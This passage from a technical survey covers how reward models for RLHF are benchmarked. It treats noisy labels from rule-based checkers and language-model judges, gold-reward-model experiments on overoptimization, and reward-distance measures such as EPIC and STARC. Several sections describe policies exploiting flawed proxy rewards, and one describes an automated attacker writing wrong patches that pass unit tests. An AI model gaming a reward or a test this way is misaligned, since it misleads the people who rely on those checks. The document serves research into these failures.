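A program that grades answers applies the same rule to each one and ignores style. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, puts the precision of rule-based mathematics checkers at 99% or more, so an answer they accept is almost certainly correct.

Rejections are much less reliable. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers on average, and *TinyV* (2025) traces wrong rejections mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference solution. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran the rewrites through four checkers. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Many of the failures came from trivial changes, such as adding a full stop to an expression the checker had accepted.

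One of the four also accepts wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejects 9,001 when the answer is 9,000, but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

Xin's rewrites are artificial, and the checkers may make mistakes less often on real answers. But Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 real rejections, in which 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct.

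How much this damages a benchmark depends on the language model that wrote the answers. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the builders pair each accepted answer with a rejected one. If the language model solves half the problems, the rejected answers include 7 correct ones for every 50 wrong ones, so 12% of the pairs consist of two correct answers. If it solves 90% of the problems, which is the upper limit for most questions in PPE, 56% of the pairs do. The label on such a pair is meaningless rather than reversed, so a perfect reward model would agree with it half the time by chance. If 12% of the pairs were like this, that model would score 94%.

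Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems with tests for the solutions. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests can also be too strict. In another case Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. They conclude that whether a verifier accepts too much or too little depends on what it checks and who built it.

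### Language-model judges

Language models are cheap labellers, and they do well when one answer is clearly better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, and the best agreed with 95.5% of the labels. Liu and colleagues found that language models with human guidance matched a set of trusted labels more often than human annotators did on their own.

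Results are worse on everyday questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared ten judges. The best score was 90.0% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, but 74.2% on votes from Chatbot Arena. Some of that gap must come from noise in the votes.

Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges, asked whether a response was correct, approved one that consisted of a single colon. More commonly, judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers. If one answer in each of these pairs is better, one of the two verdicts is wrong whichever answer it is, so at least 7% of this judge's verdicts across both orders are wrong.

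Benchmark builders can have two models judge each item and keep only the items on which they agree, as in the factuality domain of RewardBench 2. This helps only to a limited extent, because language models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, yet their errors on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.44, so their combined votes were about as informative as two independent votes.

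If two judges are each right on 90% of pairs and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, they are both right on about 85% and both wrong on about 5%, so 5.5% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

### Answers made worse on purpose

A benchmark builder who plants an error in a good answer knows which version is better without asking anyone. RewardBench contains many such pairs. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students re-judged 50 of the RewardBench pairs that ten leading reward models most often got wrong, where bad labels should be most common. Their majority verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time. With only 50 pairs, this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% among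 the pairs these models most often get wrong.

Deliberately spoiling an answer doesn't always work. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one answer that met a user's particular wishes and another that deliberately ignored them. Human reviewers sent back at least one answer in 156 of the 2,830 pairs (5.5%), and 26 pairs needed a second rewrite. Without the review, some of those pairs would have entered the benchmark with doubtful labels.

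An answer that is worse in the intended way may also be worse in other ways. The rejected answers were supposed to match the preferred ones in general quality, but reviewers rated their helpfulness between 4.30 and 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones. A reward model could therefore rank some of these pairs correctly without using any information about the user. Frick and colleagues also object that planted errors introduce unintended differences.

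### Noise that grows as answers get closer

Labellers rarely confuse an excellent answer with a terrible one. Sun and colleagues express this by making the chance of a correct label a function of the reward gap:

P(correct label) = σ( β × |r_G(x, A) − r_G(x, B)| ).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and β measures the labeller's skill. At β = 0 every label is a coin flip, and as β grows the labels approach perfect accuracy. With β = 4, a labeller is right 99.9% of the time when comparing answers worth 0.90 and −0.80, 83% of the time for answers worth 0.50 and 0.10, and 52% of the time for answers worth 0.50 and 0.48. If this model is right, most wrong labels fall on pairs whose answers are worth nearly the same.

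The chance that a label is correct depends only on the product of the labeller's skill and the gap in quality between the two answers, so more varied answers help as much as better labellers. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the quality of a language model's answers follows a bell curve, multiplying the variance of that quality by ten raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. Benchmark builders usually narrow the gap to make a benchmark hard, either by taking both answers from the same language model or by discarding pairs in which one answer is clearly better. When people or language models supply the labels, this also makes the labels noisier, so some of the apparent difficulty may come from wrong labels.

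The formula suggests that experts and crowdworkers should disagree less when the two competing language models are further apart in overall quality, but Jha found no such drop in the MultiPref data. Their majority labels differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from widely separated ones. This test is indirect, since a strong model sometimes writes the worse answer. Still, it suggests that experts and crowdworkers often disagree about what makes an answer good, and that a wider gap in quality would not resolve that disagreement.

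### What wrong labels do to a score

A reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy on pairs and q the share of labels that are right. If their errors are independent,

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q).

With labels that are right 90% of the time, this gives:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
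| 95% | 86% |
| 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% |

A perfect reward model scores 90%, because it is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. The two imperfect models stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. As long as the labels are right more than half the time, independent noise shrinks the gaps between scores but doesn't change their expected order. So a benchmark with noisy labels can still be used to compare reward models if it has enough items.

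When a reward model shares the labeller's bias, a benchmark can rank it above a more accurate one. Suppose the labeller gets 10% of pairs wrong, always by preferring a worse answer that is longer, and a reward model makes the same mistakes. The model's true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 100% because it agrees with every label. A perfect reward model scores only 90%.

An imperfect reward model can score as well as a perfect one if it shares some of the labeller's errors. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the reward model agrees with 82% of the labels. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, it agrees with 90%, the same as a perfect reward model would. The 0.44 comes from Kohli's judges, and the correlation between a given reward model's errors and those in a given set of labels could be higher or lower. To avoid shared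 errors, Kohli did not use RewardBench 2, because GPT-4o and Claude helped to label it and models from both families were among the judges under test.

If an independent check finds that about 90% of a benchmark's labels are right, a reward model that scores 95% on it must be reproducing some of the labeller's mistakes.

### Order without magnitude

Even perfect labels would give only the order of the answers. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same label as 0.1 and −0.8, or −0.7 and −0.8. The label doesn't show how large the gap is. It also doesn't show how good the preferred answer is, which can determine whether an incorrect ranking harms training.

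Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how much this can cost. In one of their examples, a language model can't tell three kinds of question apart and has to use the same strategy for all of them. With illustrative numbers filled in, the true rewards might be:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
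| Question 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

C is the best strategy overall, but it never comes first on a question, and A beats it on two of the three. Standard RLHF is equivalent in this setting to a voting rule that gives each strategy two points for a first place and one for a second. Under that rule, A wins with four points to C's three. If every 0.9 were 0.1 instead, all the preferences would stay the same, but C would be the worst strategy, with a total of 0.3. No algorithm given only the preferences can distinguish the two cases.

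Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only preferences, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free preferences. It is a worst-case result in a simplified model of training, and they accept that RLHF has worked well for following instructions and for safety. They expect the damage mainly in reasoning, where a robust habit such as checking one's work seldom produces the best-looking answer to any single question.

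Noisy votes can contain more information about the size of a reward gap than noiseless ones. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 1. If the vote is unanimous, the gap could be any large number. Estimating the gap this way requires many votes on the same pair, but a typical benchmark publishes only one label per pair. Zhao and colleagues also prove that their limit still holds under one form of Bradley-Terry noise.

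Builders can ask annotators how much better one answer is, as well as which one they prefer. Some datasets have annotators say whether an answer is "slightly" or "significantly" better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such grades, and the models' predictions for new pairs were within one grade of the label about 85% of the time. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labellers gave a willingness to pay with each choice, which took them only 6 to 10% longer per item. Grades like "significantly better" describe the gap between two answers but not how good either one is. Rating each answer separately would show that, as does a verifier that marks each answer correct or incorrect.

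### Whose reward

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by noise, such as slips of attention and unclear guidelines, from signal, meaning real differences between people on questions that have no single answer. The discussion so far has treated both as error. If two readers want different things from a poem, both of their labels can be right, and we can't say which one matches r_G until someone decides whose preferences r_G represents.

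Developers make that decision when they hire annotators. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI selected its labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Selecting labellers this way partly explains high agreement among them.

Personalized RewardBench tries to test reward models against individual preferences. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash used this list to write the preferred answer, and wrote the rejected answer to avoid those points.

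The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, ranked 72% to 76% of the pairs correctly, depending on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, one of the leaders on RewardBench 2, ranked 67% to 72% correctly. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the user's list, it ranked 98% to 99% correctly.

The reward models scored low in the main test, but they received no information about the user. They could only predict what a typical person would want, so the test measures how far typical and individual wishes overlap. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made most kinds of reward model worse. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes, scores recovered and often rose above their original level.

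Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts results. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and then to train that model with PPO. Another language model scored the output against each user's list. They compared the order of the six reward models on the benchmark with their order by result, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones:

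| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Ma and colleagues call their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, which is far too strong a claim for a correlation of 0.37 across six models. Shuffling the six at random would give a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. They respond to the concern about sample size by noting that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject, but this only makes each accuracy more precise, and the sample is still six models. The least accurate of them, InternLM2-1.8B, averaged 54% on the benchmark, barely better than guessing, yet it produced the second-best policy, almost level with the best (0.329 against 0.333).

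Still, pooled votes or objective correctness are arguably good enough for many purposes. A company that offers one chatbot to everybody has to aim for some kind of average, and an arithmetic mistake is wrong for every user. Frick and colleagues built PPE on both pooled votes and correctness, explicitly assuming that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Pooling also cancels out a lot of disagreement. When Jha ranked the six language models in MultiPref by the experts' labels and then by the crowdworkers', the two rankings were identical.

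But the cancellation works only when the competitors are far enough apart. Jha estimates that changing annotators would reorder at least one model 28% of the time with six models, 86% of the time with ten, and almost always with twenty. The ten-model estimate assumes gaps of 2.2 points between neighbours, similar to the two to three points between the leading reward models on RewardBench 2. Jha's estimates are for language models ranked by win rate, so the effect on reward-model scores could be larger or smaller.

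## Experiments that supply their own ground truth

To study how large reward errors are and how they affect training, researchers choose a function to serve as the ground truth, which lets them compute r_G for any output. For language models, the function is usually a large reward model. In small simulated environments, it is a formula the researchers wrote.

### The gold reward model method

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to measure overoptimization, in which a policy's proxy reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Developers had often seen this form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Measuring it with human judgments would have been very expensive, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

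The experiment replaces the people with a "gold" reward model:

1. The researchers took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and defined its score as the true reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the comparisons. The proxies learned which answer won but not the gold scores.
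4. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling.
5. The gold model scored the policy's outputs at many points along the way.

The labels contain no mistakes because the gold score is the truth by definition. If the gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises, the cause must be something the proxy failed to learn from the comparisons.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

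That is what happened. As optimization went on, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per prompt. Best-of-N would become no better than a single draw at a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. The reinforcement learning curve bends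 more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d.

The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed that it also held for N up to 60,000, so it wasn't simply chosen to fit all the data.

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, the same α could be used for every proxy size, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

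Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxies failing on text unlike their training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the gold scores have three times the variance of the noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings 0.75 points of gold reward on average, so the policy improves less than its proxy score suggests but never gets worse.

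### Later versions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public set of data and models for RLHF research, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They explain that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

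They also gave the proxies wrong labels for 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators. If they chose those pairs at random, this imitates real disagreement only roughly, since people probably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality.

The method is well suited to testing remedies for overoptimization because the gold score directly measures their effect. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. This prevented overoptimization in best-of-N sampling, even with 12,500 samples. With PPO, preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. Without the ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and noticeably reduced performance.

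Other papers keep the design but change the models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same AlpacaFarm gold model with proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a gold model trained from Llama3-8B on 57,000 public preference pairs. That model relabelled 30,000 examples for the proxies and then graded every algorithm in the comparison.

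Razin et al. and Shang et al. both used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as their ground truth. Shang et al. trained policies on 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, rather than on proxies trained with the ground-truth model's labels. If a proxy has learned only from the ground-truth model's labels, any disagreement between them is the proxy's error, but a reward model trained on other data may disagree with ArmoRM because ArmoRM is wrong.

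Researchers can also build the proxy by altering the true reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the two are identical except among the top-scoring answers, where the proxy gives lower scores to better answers. The experimenters therefore know where every error is, and they put the errors where they are most likely to affect best-of-N.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses the largest gold model among these experiments, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. The proxies, also Qwen3 models, compare two stories and pick the better one. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before choosing, while "answer-only" judges just choose. At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often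 than answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

### True rewards written down exactly

An experiment doesn't need a gold reward model if it is small enough to specify every true reward directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a policy with a few possible outputs and states every probability and reward. The policy's average true reward starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that the policy rarely produces, and another mainly overrates an output that is already common. The largest overestimate is 0.9 in both cases. As the policy optimizes the first proxy, its true reward rises to 0.67 and later falls to 0.40. With the second proxy, its true reward falls from the start. The size of the largest error alone therefore doesn't determine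 how training will affect true reward.

Researchers working on robots and games had already looked for a better measure of the distance between two reward functions. In their setting, a reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Simply comparing the numbers is misleading, because very different numbers can call for the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores three kinds of difference:

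- adding a constant to every reward
- multiplying every reward by a positive number
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards.

For example, potential shaping can give points for each step towards a goal and take them back for each step away. Over a long run, these added points cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

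EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. Increasing Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the change disappears. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

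Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze with a known true reward. They measured the distances on transitions from a policy that moved at random, and again on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. They also trained a policy on each reward function and measured its return, the total true reward it collected:

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, mixed behaviour | Return of the trained policy |
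|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage scores better than any of the learned rewards, but a policy trained on it does about as badly as the worst of them. A benchmark of chatbot answers has the same weakness, because it can't reveal errors on kinds of answer that it doesn't contain, and training may lead the policy to produce those answers.

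EPIC also doesn't account for how the environment responds to actions, so its averages include transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this because a learned reward may be inaccurate on those transitions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities. These distances are unaffected by shaping, positive scaling and rewards for impossible transitions. They are also unaffected by differences that leave an action's expected reward unchanged. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second is equivalent to 0.5 in both.

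A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong reward, and that a large distance means a substantial loss is possible. In random environments with 32 states, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, whose actual distance is 0, and 1.38 for a random reward.

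Both distances require the numerical values of the true reward, but preference labels give only the order of the answers. For example, a proxy might score three answers to one prompt 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0. For a single prompt answered in one step, the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the proxy scores and the true rewards. If the true rewards are also 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, the distance is 0. If they are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0, it is 0.42. The preference labels are the same in both cases, and the proxy's ranking accuracy is 100%.

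*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited error-free comparisons would not change this. Gaps inferred from noisy votes are reliable only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula.

### A reference order from expert behaviour

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) try to evaluate reward models without knowing the true reward's values. They start from recordings of an expert and a weaker policy, and assume that the expert behaves optimally under the true reward. They use the expert's recordings to estimate how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards. They then train a copy of the weaker policy and shift it, step by step, towards the actions with the highest estimates.

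If the estimates are exact, each new policy in this series is provably better than the one before. To test a reward model, the researchers use it to compute the average return of every policy in the series and compare the resulting order with the known one, using Spearman's rank correlation. They tried this on a grid puzzle, where an agent needs a key to open a door, and on a simulated running robot. In both, the true reward was available as a check:

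| Reward function | Agreement, grid puzzle | Agreement, robot | STARC distance, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Shaped copy of the true reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Small bonus for a side goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large bonus for a side goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Uninformative reward | −0.94 | −0.93 | 1.89 |

The new measure ranked the reward functions correctly. The STARC estimate had access to the true reward but wrongly placed the shaped copy further from it than the reward with a small side bonus. Wang and colleagues also tried an existing measure based on pairwise preferences, which gave a perfect score to every reward function except the uninformative one. Benchmarks that count correctly ranked pairs may therefore miss differences between reward functions too.

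Still, the test covered only five hand-made reward functions on two tasks. The guarantee of steady improvement can fail if there are too few recordings to estimate the expert's values well, and a high score means little outside the situations the recordings cover. The assumption about the expert would also be hard to defend for chatbots, because the preferred answers in a benchmark come from many different models, and an answer can be better than the alternative without being optimal.

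### How far to trust a gold model

Gleave and colleagues had suggested another way around the missing values: train a reward function on a large set of human data and use it in place of the truth. Such a function would serve as a gold model, and EPIC, their measure of distance between reward functions, shows why it would need to be close to the truth. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a proxy's distance from the truth is at most the sum of its distance from the gold model and the gold model's distance from the truth, and at least the difference between them. Suppose the gold model is 0.3 from the truth, and two proxies are 0.1 and 0.2 from the gold model. The first proxy is then between 0.2 and 0.4 from the truth and the second between 0.1 and 0.5, so the one that looks worse could be better. For chatbot answers, nobody knows the gold model's distance from the truth.

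Raychev and colleagues report that their gold model matches the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote all of those stories. The model may be less reliable on stories from a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps. In one setting, when the policy's rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise this repetition, because it is only noticeable across many stories.

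Gold models and proxies often come from the same model family. In the original experiment they were all GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that, because reward models may be correlated, their results might not hold for real human labels. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer answers raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement. Shared biases therefore tend to make overoptimization look milder than it is.

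Raychev and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own main result. Their gold model is an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the proxies that did best. On unfamiliar text, all of these models might fall back on preferences inherited from the original Qwen3. They suggest comparing the gold model with its version before fine-tuning, but haven't done so.

Another problem arises when the same gold model labels the test and grades the trained policies. This is partly unavoidable, because a study of whether accuracy predicts training results has to use the same r_G for both. But a reward model that shares ArmoRM's quirks will look accurate and also tend to train policies that ArmoRM scores highly. This should inflate the correlation between accuracy and results, so a weak correlation in such an experiment is more convincing than a strong one.

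One reply is to repeat the experiment with a different judge. Shang and colleagues did so with a second gold model and, separately, with a GPT model that compared the policies' answers. They found similar trends both times. This makes it less likely that their results depend on ArmoRM's quirks, but all three judges could still share a bias.

The same check went less well for Raychev and colleagues. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best policies of each kind, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons, which the researchers call inconclusive. It looks worse than that when set against the gold model's ratings:

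| Size of the judge used in training | Lead in gold rating (Elo points) | Win rate implied by that lead | Win rate with the outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 135 | 69% | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| 14 billion | 269 | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) |

The implied rates assume the usual Elo scale, and comparing peak ratings may exaggerate the lead. Even so, both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce with 40 comparisons. The outside judge's results may also favor answer-only training, but they don't support an advantage as large as the one measured by the gold model. Because the outside judge is another Qwen3 model, its results can't rule out a preference shared by Qwen3 models.

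Human votes would avoid that problem, but they are expensive. Reliably telling a true win rate of 52.5% from 50% takes about 3,100 comparisons for one pair of policies. The main experiment had 16 training runs with about 47 snapshots each, so people could check only a few final policies, not the whole course of training.

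## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of optimization

People or a gold model can grade a policy only after it has been trained. Developers use benchmarks to avoid training a policy for every candidate reward model, which makes sense only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Malik and colleagues describe RewardBench 2 as "highly correlated with downstream performance", while Shang and colleagues write that accuracy often correlates poorly with results after RLHF.

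In each of the experiments behind these claims, researchers optimize one starting policy against several reward models, grade the resulting policies, and calculate the correlation between benchmark accuracy and grade. Published correlations range from below zero to 0.87. Much of this variation comes from differences in the optimization method, the range of reward models, and how closely the benchmark resembles the training.

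### A controlled experiment with label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained each one on its own copy of a set of about 105,000 public preference pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped in each copy. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 comparisons. A proxy's accuracy is how often it agrees with the gold model about which of two RewardBench answers is better.

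They optimized a Llama 3 policy against each reward model, once by best-of-N sampling with N = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. To grade the results they defined the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J_proxy − J_start) / (J_gold − J_start).

J_start is the average gold reward of the starting policy. J_proxy and J_gold are the averages after optimization against the proxy and the gold model, respectively, with the same settings. If the policy starts at 1.0 and reaches 2.5 with the proxy and 3.0 with the gold model, the ratio is (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, so the proxy produced three quarters of the improvement that the gold model did. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means that optimization against the proxy made the policy worse.

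| Relation between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate proxy. It is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the resulting policy, so it would be 1 if that policy always came first. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would give 0.31. Picking the most accurate proxy is clearly better than picking at random, but it often misses the best policy.

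The conditions here favour accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differ only in the noise in their labels and the test uses the same prompts as the optimization. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, the correlation for best-of-N was much lower than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they contain less information than 90 separate experiments would. A second set of PPO runs with the same reward models, again without a KL penalty, gave a Spearman correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61.

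Accuracy would predict overoptimization perfectly if each proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let d be the share of any gain in proxy reward that also appears in gold reward. For randomly drawn pairs of answers,

d = sin²( π × (accuracy − ½) ).

If a proxy's errors were independent noise, half of the gain would be real at 75% accuracy and about 90% of it at 90% accuracy, so two proxies with the same accuracy would give the same result. In the experiment, they often gave different results. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, best-of-N hardly ever lowered the gold reward. When it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, even though some of these pairs had similar accuracy to pairs in the first group. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so some proxies must systematically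 overrate certain answers, and accuracy doesn't show which ones do.

### Best-of-N is easier to predict than PPO

Malik and colleagues ran the largest experiment on best-of-N. A fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for every prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test scores of the answers they selected.

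A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for such a correlation. It converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models, and converts the two results back. For r = 0.87 and n = 113, the interval is 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula assumes independent reward models and many of these share a base model or training data.

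The result also depends on the language model that wrote the answers. When the researchers used stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had less to choose between. Scores on the seven tests no longer correlated even with one another. The benchmark may therefore be less useful to a developer who applies best-of-N to a strong model than the correlation of 0.87 suggests.

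For PPO, they used 17 reward models, again with Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu models, decent to good | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu models, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
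| Tulu models trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct models | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

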